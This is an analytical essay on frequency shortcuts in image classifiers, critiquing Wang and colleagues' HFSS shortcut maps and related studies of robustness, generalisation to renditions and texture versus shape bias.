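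The count also depends on how much of the spectrum the maps keep. For the ResNet18 at a threshold of 0.6, it rises from 16 classes with about 5% of the frequencies to 61 with 8%, 276 with 13% and 516 with 22%. Wang and colleagues note that images with 22% of their frequencies look almost like the originals apart from some artefacts, so a high TPR at that size is unsurprising. The rule sets no limit on how many frequencies a set can contain and still count as small.

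CCT and the ResNet50 have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-1k images (80.57% and 80.1%), but CCT has almost five times as many classes above 0.6. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that CCT is more prone to learning shortcuts. It could also mean that CCT copes better with missing information in general. For the three classes above 0.9, CCT's average TPR was higher on complete images than on filtered ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that a network with a strong shortcut may still use other information.

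On CIFAR-10, the ResNet18 had six classes with a TPR of at least 0.6, the ResNet34 had three, and the ResNet50 had two. The aeroplane and bird classes reached this threshold in all three networks. The larger networks had higher TPRs for aeroplanes (0.988 and 0.995) than the ResNet18 (0.709). Wang and colleagues conclude that greater capacity reduces shortcut learning but does not prevent it.

Only one ImageNet-1k class, "window screen" (insect mesh), exceeded 0.9 for the ResNet18. The network recognised 66% of the complete images and 94% of the filtered ones, which would be 33 and 47 of the 50 test images. The ResNet50 and ViT-B gave similar results. Wang and colleagues take the higher figure for filtered images as evidence that the networks rely mainly on the dominant frequencies and have not learned other features of the class.

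### Whether the mask or the image determines the answer

The 2025 rule drops the 2023 requirement of a high FPR, on the grounds that a high TPR alone shows that the frequencies are sufficient. Dropping the FPR matters more for HFSS than for the older method, because HFSS looks for the lowest loss on one class and ignores how the network classifies images of other classes under the same mask. For the ox class, for example, a mask can achieve a low loss either by preserving what distinguishes oxen from other classes or by turning every photograph into something the network classifies as an ox.

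Networks sometimes give the same answer to almost any degraded image. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), AlexNet and another early convolutional network, GoogLeNet, classified noisy photographs from 16 categories. When the noise was strong enough, both answered "bottle" nearly every time. Their TPR for bottles would have been close to 1, even though their answers carried almost no information about the pictures. The favoured category usually differed between networks and between experiments, and did not simply reflect how common each category was in training.

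A network can perform badly without this collapse. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) reports that networks trained on distorted images spread their answers almost evenly over the 16 categories, even when their accuracy was low. Ordinary ImageNet networks have not trained on images with 95% of the frequencies missing, so they may strongly favour certain answers in the HFSS tests.

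"Window screen" is a natural candidate for such a preference. A screen is a fine, regular mesh, and a photograph reduced to a few scattered frequencies is a sum of regular waves, so many filtered photographs may look like screens to the network, whatever they originally showed. Filtering cannot add information about whether a screen is present, so the 14 extra correct answers must come either from removing details that had misled the network or from making it more likely to answer "window screen". The test set contains 49,950 images of other things, so an FPR of 1% would mean about 500 false recognitions alongside the 47 correct ones.

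The ImageNet-10 results rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which the ResNet18 predicts the same class for every heavily filtered image. Only one class could then have a TPR above zero, but six reached at least 0.6. Either the filtered images retain information about their classes or different masks push the network towards different classes, and the TPRs don't show which.

Computing the FPR would require running each final mask on the test images of all classes. This would take 5,000 evaluations for ImageNet-10 and 50 million for ImageNet-1k, the latter taking about 40 hours at the speed of the original search. A low FPR would show that the surviving frequencies identify the class, while a high one would leave open whether this particular mask was responsible, as it did for the 2023 maps.

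Random masks of the same size could settle that. They should also have the same patchy layout, which a program could ensure by going through the six stages and choosing masks at random instead of by loss. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) develops a suitable test for a different kind of mask, one that selects neurons in audio-language models. It compares the result x for the real mask with the results for K matched random masks. In its standard form, the test statistic is

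$$T=\frac{x-\bar y}{s\sqrt{1+1/K}}$$

where $\bar y$ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the random masks' results. Suppose that 20 random masks gave TPRs for airliners with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The HFSS result of 0.88 would then have a T of 9.5, far beyond what chance would produce. If a few random masks happened to send nearly every image to "airliner", the mean might be 0.30 and the standard deviation 0.35. The same TPR would give a T of only 1.6, which is unremarkable with 20 masks.

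The test counts each mask, rather than each image, as one observation. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* reports that when masks were compared image by image, 75–95% of random masks differed significantly from the others. Any two masks change some of the network's answers, so a difference between them does not show that either is unusual.

Even a large T for the TPR would be partly expected for HFSS, because the search has picked the best of thousands of masks. Applying the test to the TPR minus the FPR would be more informative, because this difference is zero when a network gives an answer equally often whether or not the object is present. Wang and colleagues report neither FPRs nor random-mask comparisons for the HFSS maps.

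A different selection rule could also avoid the problem. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, gave each frequency an adjustable weight and used gradient descent to minimise

$$\sum_x e^{[L(\bar x)-L(x)]^2}+\lambda\lVert M\rVert$$

Here $\bar x$ is the filtered image, M is the mask of weights, and λ sets how strongly the method favours a sparse mask. The first term penalises any change in the loss, including an improvement. The method would therefore penalise a mask that raised the recognition of window screens from 66% to 94%, because it distorts the network's behaviour, whereas HFSS would rank such a mask higher. If the sum includes images of every class, the method also penalises a mask that pushes the network towards giving images of other classes the same label.

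Karantzas and colleagues also tested whether their network needed the frequencies it had kept. Using greyscale photographs from five ImageNet classes, they found a mask for each image and deleted only the frequencies in that mask. People could still recognise the pictures, but the network's performance fell by about 45%. The same test on an HFSS map would remove about 5% of the frequencies. If the network's TPR for the class hardly changed, the set would be sufficient but not necessary, and the claim that the network relies on it in place of other features would be false for that set. This outcome is quite possible even for a class with a very high TPR, because repeated searches find different sufficient sets.

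## How frequency shortcuts affect accuracy on new kinds of images

A network that relies on a few frequencies should do well on new images that contain them and badly on images that lack them. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2023 on drawings, paintings and toys, and in 2025 on several larger test sets. An earlier experiment had shown that changing an image's frequencies can make a network misclassify it even when people still recognise the object.

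### Filtered copies of the same photographs

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, made two altered copies of CIFAR-10. One kept only the frequencies within 11 steps of the centre of the spectrum, about 37% of the total. For the other, they deleted each frequency with 10% probability, using the same random mask for all the images. They judged by eye that the objects remained easy to recognise. They then trained very deep ResNets on each of the three versions (the original and the two copies) and tested each network on all three. These are the error rates for the 200-layer networks.

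| Training images | Unfiltered test | Low-frequency test | Randomly filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-frequency | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The low frequencies contain enough information to classify the images, since a network trained on them alone misclassified only 7.1%. The network trained on unfiltered photographs made more than three times as many errors on the same test. Jo and Bengio concluded that networks tend to learn the surface statistics of their training images. They doubted that training on all three versions taught the network anything more about the objects, although it closed most of the gap.

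Jo and Bengio found a smaller gap with photographs of house numbers. The low-frequency mask kept 61 of the 1,024 frequencies, about 6%, and the 200-layer network trained on unfiltered digits still classified 92% of the filtered digits correctly. People can also read the filtered digits, so high accuracy from a few per cent of the frequencies is not always a sign of a shortcut. Jo and Bengio used the same masks for every class, so they did not test whether a class has its own frequencies.

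### Drawings, paintings and toys

For their 2023 study, Wang and colleagues built a test set called ImageNet-SCT, short for "ShortCut Tests". Each of its ten classes is related to a class of ImageNet-10 and has 70 images in seven styles: art, cartoon, DeviantArt (an online art community), painting, sculpture, sketch and toy. The network is correct if it chooses the related training class, such as "container ship" for a fishing vessel.

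Three of the pairs were designed to test particular shortcuts. Horses are shaped roughly like zebras but have no stripes, so a shortcut based on the zebra's texture is missing. Fishing vessels have textures like those of container ships but a somewhat different shape, so a texture shortcut is present. Tabby cats are shaped like Siamese cats, so a shape shortcut is present.

The table gives the ResNet18's TPRs. The last column shows whether HFSS later found a strong shortcut for the training class, meaning a TPR of at least 0.6 on filtered photographs.

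| Training class | New class | TPR, photographs | TPR, new images | Strong shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Military aircraft | 0.96 | 0.33 | yes |
| Wagon | Car | 0.80 | 0.41 | no |
| Humming bird | Lorikeet | 0.94 | 0.44 | no |
| Siamese cat | Tabby cat | 0.98 | 0.27 | yes |
| Ox | Holstein | 0.92 | 0.33 | yes |
| Golden retriever | Labrador retriever | 0.90 | 0.40 | no |
| Tailed frog | Tree frog | 0.84 | 0.41 | yes |
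| Zebra | Horse | 0.96 | 0.03 | yes |
| Container ship | Fishing vessel | 0.94 | 0.43 | yes |
| Trailer truck | Fire truck | 0.96 | 0.61 | no |
| Average | | 0.92 | 0.37 | |

Most of the overall fall in accuracy can be explained without frequency shortcuts. The network learned from only about 13,000 photographs and then had to classify sketches and sculptures of related but different things. Wang and colleagues present fire trucks as a good example of generalisation because they found no shortcut for trailer trucks, but even there accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.61.

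The average TPR fell more for the six classes with a strong shortcut (from 0.93 to 0.30) than for the other four (from 0.90 to 0.47). On the new images, the ResNet50 similarly averaged 0.30 for its five classes with a strong shortcut and 0.45 for the rest. These averages, which neither paper reports, fit the idea that shortcuts harm generalisation. But they cover only ten classes, and some of the new classes resemble their training class much more closely than others.

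The horse is the most striking case and the hardest to interpret. The ResNet18 labelled 2 of the 70 horses "zebra", and the five other networks tested in 2023 each did so for at most 4. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a texture shortcut that stopped the networks from learning the zebra's shape. Yet the network trained with SIN, which had recognised only 3 of 50 zebras from its own zebra map, labelled none of the horses "zebra". So the failure does not follow the measured strength of the shortcut, although the 2023 search may have missed a shortcut in that network. It is also debatable whether "zebra" is the right answer, since stripes distinguish a zebra from a horse. A network choosing between "zebra" and "ox" for a plain brown animal has some reason to choose "ox".

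### The claim of illusory generalisation

Wang and colleagues argue that shortcuts can also make a network's test score suggest that it generalises better than it does. If drawings of fishing vessels contain the same frequency patterns as photographs of container ships, the network can classify the drawings correctly without having learned what a ship is.

As evidence, they state that tabby cats and fishing vessels both had above-average TPRs. This is true of fishing vessels in five of the six networks, but the ResNet18's margin is small. It classified 30 of 70 images correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.32 to 0.55, and this includes the average of 0.37. For tabby cats, only the SIN network was above average, at 0.491 against 0.487, and the other five networks were below average.

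A high score is an illusion in this sense only if the shortcut frequencies produced it. The filtered images from ImageNet-SCT allow a partial check. When Wang and colleagues kept only the frequencies in the ResNet18's container-ship map, the network answered "container ship" for 15 of the 70 fishing vessels, where that answer counted as correct, and for 214 of the 630 other images. Only 6.6% of these answers were right, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing. On the complete images, 30 of its 45 "container ship" answers were right. The frequencies in the 2023 map therefore cannot by themselves explain how this network recognised fishing vessels.

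Other networks fit the claim somewhat better. On images filtered with its own map, the AugMix network classified 35 fishing vessels and 126 other images as "container ship", so about 22% of those classifications were right, compared with about 14% for the ResNet50. A more direct test would be to remove the map's frequencies from the fishing-vessel images, as Karantzas and colleagues did with their masks, and see whether recognition fell sharply.

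### Higher accuracy after filtering

In 2025, Wang and colleagues filtered ImageNet-SCT again, using HFSS maps. For seven of the ten classes, the ResNet18's true positive rate was higher with about 5% of the frequencies than with all of them. It rose from 0.40 to 0.87 for tree frogs and from 0.27 to 0.89 for tabby cats. Wang and colleagues take the high rates as evidence that the shortcuts are present in the new images and contribute to the network's performance on them.

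But a rise after filtering can also mean, as with the window screens, that the map makes the network more likely to give that answer for images of all kinds. The horses suggest this, because their TPR rose from 0.03 to 0.24 with the zebra map. The network called 17 horses "zebra" instead of 2, even though horses have no stripes for the map to preserve. The SIN network gave a clearer example in 2023, when Wang and colleagues still reported FPRs. With its siamese-cat map, it answered "siamese cat" for 65 of the 70 tabby cats and 469 of the 630 other images.

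In Wang and colleagues' supplement, the ResNet50 recognised only 3 of 50 wagons from the wagon map but about 36 of 70 cars from the same map, and 4 of 50 trailer trucks but 49 of 70 fire trucks. It is hard to see why a map that fails on most photographs of wagons should work for toy cars and sketches of cars. The paper does not explain these figures, and they may contain an error.

Wang and colleagues also took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on resized images from ImageNet-10. The ResNet18 recognised 96% of the airliners, compared with an average of 62% over all ten classes, and it recognised every airliner after filtering. Filtering also raised its recognition rate for humming birds from 62% to 78%. The ImageNet-10 images are photographs, like those in CIFAR-10, so the aeroplane and bird patterns plausibly survive in them. But without false positive rates, these increases after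 filtering are open to the same doubt as the frog result.

### Shortcut classes among the thousand classes of ImageNet

Wang and colleagues used their threshold rule to identify the shortcut classes of each of the four networks they had searched for shortcuts on ImageNet-1k. They then compared the average TPR of those classes with that of all the other classes, using unfiltered images from five tests.

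| Test | Images | Shortcut classes compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | New photographs, which other researchers collected by the original procedure | Better |
| ImageNet-C | Test photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortions | Better |
| FGSM | Test photographs with small changes calculated to mislead the network | Better |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 classes | About the same |
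| ImageNet-R | Cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 classes | Worse |

ImageNet-C comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), which defines 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. FGSM stands for fast gradient sign method. It changes an image x with label y in one step:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

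The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss, and ε is the size of the change. Wang and colleagues used ε = 4/255, which is four steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale and barely visible to people.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to texture. New photographs keep their textures, corruption and small adversarial changes leave much of the texture intact, and sketches and renditions replace it. In their example, the network identified a dugong, a large sea mammal, in the original photograph, with altered contrast and under an FGSM attack, but misclassified a sketch of one. Researchers disagree about whether convolutional networks favour texture in general. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

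Three of the five results have a simpler explanation, which is that shortcut classes may be easier. They already had a higher average TPR on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A class whose images look alike and differ from everything else will tend to survive the loss of 95% of its frequencies, and it will tend to survive noise and blur as well. One way to separate the two is a partial correlation. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses it for language models, whose scores on different OOD tests are bound to rise together when the model improves on its original task. For classes, let x be the TPR on filtered photographs, y the TPR on corrupted photographs and z the TPR on ordinary ones. The correlation of x and y with z held constant is

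$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If the correlation were 0.5 between x and z and 0.8 between y and z, controlling for z would reduce a correlation of 0.4 between x and y to zero, because 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0. Wang and colleagues do not control for ordinary accuracy in this way.

A class can also appear robust because the network predicts it too often. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports that Gaussian noise cut a ResNet56's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.7% to 41.6%, but that one class (the seventh, which is frogs in the usual order) did much better than the others. The network was also assigning many images of other classes to it. The comparison on ImageNet-C uses only TPRs, so such a class would appear robust there.

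### The reversal on renditions

The 2025 study's best evidence that shortcuts reduce accuracy on new kinds of images comes from ImageNet-R, a set of renditions of 200 classes. The shortcut classes were easier to classify than the others in photographs but harder in renditions, so their lower accuracy on renditions can't be explained by their being harder classes in general. Wang and colleagues repeated the search twice with different random masks and found the same reversal each time.

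This result depends on the size of the maps, however. When Wang and colleagues used maps from earlier stages of the search, which keep about 8%, 13% or 22% of the frequencies, the networks did about equally well on shortcut classes and other classes in ImageNet-R. With the largest maps, they did slightly better on shortcut classes at low thresholds. This is partly because larger maps make most classes count as shortcut classes. Wang and colleagues point out that shortcut classes still lost more accuracy between photographs and renditions. But a group with higher accuracy on photographs can lose more points even if both groups lose the same share of their correct answers. For example, a drop from 0.9 to 0.45 is larger than a drop from 0.6 to 0.3, although accuracy halves in both cases.

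At high thresholds, the comparison uses very few classes. The ResNet18 has 16 classes with a TPR above 0.6. If these were spread evenly over ImageNet, only about three would be among the 200 in ImageNet-R. A threshold of 0.1 would leave about 69, which would give a more reliable average, but a TPR of 0.1 on filtered images is weak evidence that a network relies on those frequencies.

Even a reliable reversal would not show whether the network is the cause. Some things are recognisable mainly by their texture, which a cartoon may leave out. Testing people on the same images would help. If they also found renditions of the shortcut classes harder to recognise, the classes themselves would explain at least part of the gap.

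Current models also respond very differently depending on which frequencies an image keeps. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) tested four vision-language models, which take both images and text, on hybrid pictures that combine the low frequencies of one object with the high frequencies of another. With the cutoff at 15% of the maximum frequency along each axis, the low-frequency part held only about 2% of all frequencies, and the models named the low-frequency object 42–60% of the time. With the cutoff at 30%, or about 9% of all frequencies, this rose to at least 92.7%, so a small set of frequencies can outweigh all the rest. People looking at such pictures also switch from seeing one object to seeing the other as they move further away.

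### Networks with more shortcuts and greater robustness

A network with more frequency shortcuts is not always less robust. CCT has almost five times as many strong shortcut classes as the ResNet50, but it does better on corrupted images.

| Test | CCT | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 80.57% | 80.1% |
| ImageNet-v2 | 74.81% | 74.17% |
| ImageNet-C | 57.73% | 48.85% |

CCT was also the most accurate of the four networks under FGSM attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that relying on certain frequencies can help a network if it does not stop the network from learning other features.

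This comparison cannot establish that the shortcuts caused the robustness. The two networks differ in design, and Wang and colleagues took the weights from different sources, so the training may have differed too. CCT may also be better at classifying images with missing information, which would raise both its number of shortcut classes and its score on ImageNet-C.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 models with the same architecture, so differences in architecture could not affect the results. Among other properties, they measured each model's preference for texture or shape and its accuracy on images limited to low or high frequencies. None of these properties correlated with performance on all their tests, which covered ordinary photographs, corruptions, changes of style and adversarial attacks. They did not look for sets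 of frequencies specific to single classes.

An average over corruptions can also hide opposite effects. *FastDINOv2* (2025) describes a training schedule that starts with low-frequency images and introduces high frequencies later. The resulting networks were more robust to low-frequency corruptions, such as fog and altered contrast, but more sensitive to high-frequency ones. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* also reports that fog reduces accuracy on texture images much more than blur does. CCT's lead on ImageNet-C may therefore come from particular corruptions, and a breakdown by type would show whether those corruptions leave its shortcut frequencies intact.

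A more controlled experiment makes the adversarial result look doubtful. Wang and colleagues reason that simple shortcut features resist adversarial noise because the noise hardly changes textures. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) changed how strongly a single network depends on low frequencies. They started from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and replaced the activation function in its ResNet50 image encoder with smoother versions before training it further on CIFAR-10. A much smoother function raised the ratio of the network's low-frequency sensitivity to its high-frequency sensitivity from 1.59 to 2.39. The table shows the network's accuracy before and after the change. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newer sets of photographs of the same classes, and PGD is an attack that repeats the FGSM step several times.

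| Test | Original activation | Smoother activation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 90.2% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 86.0% | 87.2% |
| FGSM | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| PGD | 41.2% | 26.6% |

Accuracy on new photographs improved slightly, while resistance to both attacks fell. A larger ResNet showed the same overall pattern, though mild smoothing improved its resistance. Chang and colleagues' experiment does not directly contradict the 2025 study, because it varied a general preference for low frequencies, whereas HFSS maps can mix low and high frequencies. It shows that a stronger preference for simple image features does not necessarily protect a network against adversarial changes, and that the same preference can help on one kind of new image and hurt on another.

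## Does accuracy on a few frequencies show a lack of semantic understanding?

A network that classifies most images of a class correctly from 1% of the frequencies may not extract "deep semantic information" from the data, Wang and colleagues reason in the supplement to their 2023 paper. They also suggest that frequency shortcuts can keep a network from learning an object's other features. They do not define "semantic", but their main example is the shape of an animal, so the word seems to mean the features by which people would identify the object. The inference has four steps:

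1. A small set of frequencies is enough for the network to recognise the class.
2. The set is specific to that class and draws images of other things towards it.
3. People would not recognise the object from those frequencies.
4. The network has therefore not learned what the object is.

Even if the first three statements are true, the last does not follow from them.

### Other routes to the same answer

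A network may have several ways to recognise an object, each sufficient on its own, just as a person can recognise a friend by voice alone and still know the friend's face. Wang and colleagues conceded this possibility in 2025 for CCT's strongest shortcuts.

The 2023 figures also contain signs of other routes. With only the frequencies in the container-ship map, the ResNet18 recognised 20 fewer ships than it had in the full images, so it had needed the deleted frequencies to recognise at least 20 ships. It also labelled 79 more images of other things "container ship", so the deleted frequencies had prevented that mistake on at least 79 images. Wang and colleagues took a high FPR on filtered images as a sign of a shortcut, but it is therefore also evidence that the network normally uses more than the shortcut.

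That extra information doesn't have to be knowledge of ships or their shapes. If the network relied on a separate small set of frequencies for each class, a complete photograph of a zebra would contain the zebra's set as well as some of the ship's, so the network would again make fewer mistakes on complete images.

The final layer of a network adds up weighted evidence for each class. Suppose one network gives a zebra 4 points for its stripes and 3 for its shape, while another gives 4 for stripes and none for shape, and both classify an image as a zebra if it scores above 3.5. Both networks recognise a zebra from its stripes alone and reject a plain horse, so these tests can't distinguish them. Halving the strength of the stripes while keeping the shape intact would, because the zebra would score 5 points in the first network and 2 in the second, and only the first would still recognise it.

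### How few frequencies, and which ones

The inference also depends on how much of the image remains. Images filtered to 22% of their frequencies look almost unchanged, so accuracy on them is no evidence that a classifier lacks semantic understanding.

People can recognize an object from only the lowest 2% of an image's frequencies, at least when the object fills most of the frame. CIFAR-10 photographs have only 2% as many frequencies as images of 224 by 224 pixels. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports human accuracy of roughly 94% on these small photographs.

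A high true positive rate from a few per cent of the frequencies is less surprising for siamese cats than for container ships, because the frequencies in the siamese cat map may preserve a blurred outline of the animal. The distinctive frequencies for container ships are those of horizontal and vertical lines.

### Whether filtered images reveal normal behaviour

Heavily filtered images are very unlike the training data, so a network's answers to them may show more about how it handles strange inputs than about how it recognises ordinary ones.

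Carter and colleagues addressed this problem for pixels instead of frequencies. Their program deleted pixels from a CIFAR-10 image one at a time, always removing the pixel whose deletion least reduced the network's confidence in its own answer, until 5% remained. They then trained new networks on only the remaining pixels to test whether those pixels carried real information about the class. For comparison, they repeated the test with randomly chosen pixels.

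| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 accuracy | ResNet18 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 92.5% | 95.2% |
| Complete | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| Complete | Random 5% of pixels | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 50.3% | 51.3% |

The two rows with random pixels show how much familiarity matters. Networks trained on such pixels got half the images right, so the pixels contained enough information to classify many images. Networks trained on complete images still scored no better than chance on random pixels.

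Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels form valid statistical patterns in the dataset, because the new networks succeeded on them. They call a network's reliance on such meaningless-looking patterns "overinterpretation". In one ImageNet photograph, for example, the pixels sufficient for a classification of "pizza" lay mostly on the plate and the table.

Their test has a weakness, however. For each image, the program used the first network's answer to choose which pixels to keep. A new network might therefore learn to infer that answer from the positions of the remaining pixels.

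Retraining on frequency maps would have a cruder version of this problem if each class's images were filtered with that class's own map, because the network could identify the classes by their missing frequencies. To avoid this, every training image would have to be filtered with the same map. Retraining on images all filtered with the zebra map, for example, would show whether those frequencies distinguish zebras from the other classes, but not whether the original network uses them when the rest of the image is present.

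### What people can recognise

Wang and colleagues did not test people on their filtered images. Carter and colleagues ran a small test with their own images, in which four participants classified 100 images with 5% of the pixels. Their average accuracy was 19%, compared with 10% for guessing.

This comparison favors the networks, because the program selected the pixels to suit a network. Other networks also did badly on them. When Carter and colleagues showed the pixels selected for one ResNet18 to another with the same design and training data, its accuracy was 25.8%. A ResNet20 reached 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. The second ResNet18's low accuracy is not a reason to think it understood ships or frogs differently from the first. A fairer comparison would search for the 5% of pixels, or of frequencies, on which a particular person does best.

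Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies matter to people. They used critical band masking, a method from hearing research that adds noise instead of deleting part of the signal. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and knife. The noise in each photograph came from one of seven frequency bands. Each band was an octave wide, which means that its highest frequency was twice its lowest. For each band, the researchers determined how much noise cut accuracy to 50%. They fitted a bell curve to the results and called it the observer's "channel". Its width in octaves, measured at half its height, is

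$$\text{bandwidth}=2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the curve.

The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, about as narrow as the channels earlier studies found for letters and striped patterns. The networks' channels ranged from 2.30 octaves for a ViT-B to 5.98 for a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. Noise at many low and high frequencies harmed the networks' performance but not people's. If depending on a narrow range of frequencies showed poor understanding, this would be stronger evidence of poor understanding in people than in networks.

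An octave can still contain many more frequencies than a DFM. A ring one octave wide around a central frequency of f cycles per image covers about $1.5\pi f^2$ frequencies. Human sensitivity typically peaks between 28 and 56 cycles per image, and a ring centered in that range would contain 7% to 29% of the frequencies in a 224 by 224 pixel image.

Masking and filtering also measure different things, and Subramanian and colleagues note that they give different results in people. Noise might confuse a network at frequencies it hardly uses in clean photographs. A channel also averages over all categories and directions, so it cannot show whether people use different frequencies for boats than for bears. The human results therefore undermine the idea that using a narrow range of frequencies is enough to show a lack of semantic understanding. We don't yet know whether people could recognise a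 container ship from its DFM, but this would be simple to test.

### The zebra clothes and the horse

The most direct evidence for the inference is a set of pictures in the 2023 paper. Wang and colleagues showed a network a photograph of a person in zebra-patterned clothes, and the network classified it as "zebra" with high confidence. They report that blending this photograph with one of a horse increased the confidence in "zebra". They conclude that the network relies mainly on texture and uses almost no information about a zebra's shape.

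The clothing photograph avoids two weaknesses of the filtering tests. It is unfiltered, so missing frequencies cannot explain the network's output, and it separates the cue from the object by showing stripes without the animal. One such picture is enough to refute the claim that this network confidently outputs "zebra" only when an animal's body is visible.

The "zebra" prediction cannot show that the network ignores shape, because the network had only ten possible answers and none of them was "person" or "clothes". "Zebra" was arguably the best choice, and a person choosing from the same list might well pick it too. The high confidence means only that the evidence for "zebra" far outweighed the evidence for the other nine classes, such as airliners and frogs.

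The blend of the horse and the striped clothes is harder to interpret. If it scored higher for "zebra" than the horse alone, that is how any good classifier should respond to stripes added to a horse. If it also scored higher than the clothes alone, something in the horse photograph must have helped, and that could be the animal's shape, which would contradict the paper's conclusion. The paper also reports the network's answer for the horse inconsistently, as "zebra" with low confidence in the text but "ox" in the caption.

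The example also doesn't involve a DFM. Stripes on a shirt may differ in width and direction from those in most photographs of zebras, and so have different frequencies. If the network still classifies the shirt as a zebra, it is responding to stripes in general. This shows a preference for texture, but not necessarily reliance on one fixed set of frequencies.

### The dispute about texture bias

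The clothing example resembles a well-known experiment from 2019, in which a team led by Robert Geirhos concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe how it worked. A style-transfer program combined the shape of an object from one category with the texture of another, producing, for example, a cat with the skin of an elephant. The test set had 1,280 of these cue-conflict images in 16 categories. If an observer chooses the shape category $n_s$ times and the texture category $n_t$ times, the shape bias is

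$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

People had a shape bias of 0.99, while most of the 76 networks that Subramanian and colleagues tested on the same images scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Networks with narrower frequency channels tended to have a higher shape bias, and bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation between networks. If using a narrow range of frequencies generally meant relying on texture, these networks should have a lower shape bias, although the cause is unclear from a correlation between networks.

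In their 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues found that classes with frequency shortcuts did relatively badly on renditions, but they did not test whether weakening a network's shortcuts reduced its preference for texture. Their description of frequency shortcuts as "an explicit cause" of texture bias is therefore stronger than their experiments support.

In 2025, Burgert and colleagues raised three objections to the cue-conflict test itself. First, the "texture" in the images also contains colours and pieces of outline. Second, it covers the background as well as the object, so the texture category takes up a larger share of the picture. Third, participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which may have steered them towards shape.

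Tests with conflicting cues show which cue a classifier favours, but not how much it relies on that cue in ordinary images. Burgert and colleagues therefore damaged one kind of information at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting images into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid for global shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting images to grey. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that people and networks retained.

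| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer trained with captions (CLIP) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape lowered the basic ResNet50's accuracy far more than reducing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this dependence considerably.

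The comparison assumes that the two kinds of damage are equally severe. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this imbalance. They described each image with a fixed set of features that did not come from any of the tested networks, and computed

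$$J=\frac{S_B}{S_W},\qquad \mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{damaged}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

$S_B$ measures how far apart the category averages are, and $S_W$ measures how widely images scatter around their own category's average. If damage reduces J from 2 to 1.5, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues compared blurred images with spatially distorted ones at similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks retained less accuracy after blurring, which again suggests that they rely on texture.

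The new transformations in this reply may explain part of the reversal. Jiang and colleagues changed both transformations in the main human comparison, replacing the edge-preserving filter with a Gaussian blur and the shuffle with a smooth distortion. In a pilot test without any matching by SDI, blur already harmed four of the five networks more than distortion did.

Blur also damages shape. The blur in the pilot test leaves about 29% of the amplitude at 28 cycles per image and almost nothing at 56, the range in which people are most sensitive to noise. A network that loses accuracy under this blur may do so because the blur removed fine outlines as well as textures. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the transformations, networks, images and features they chose.

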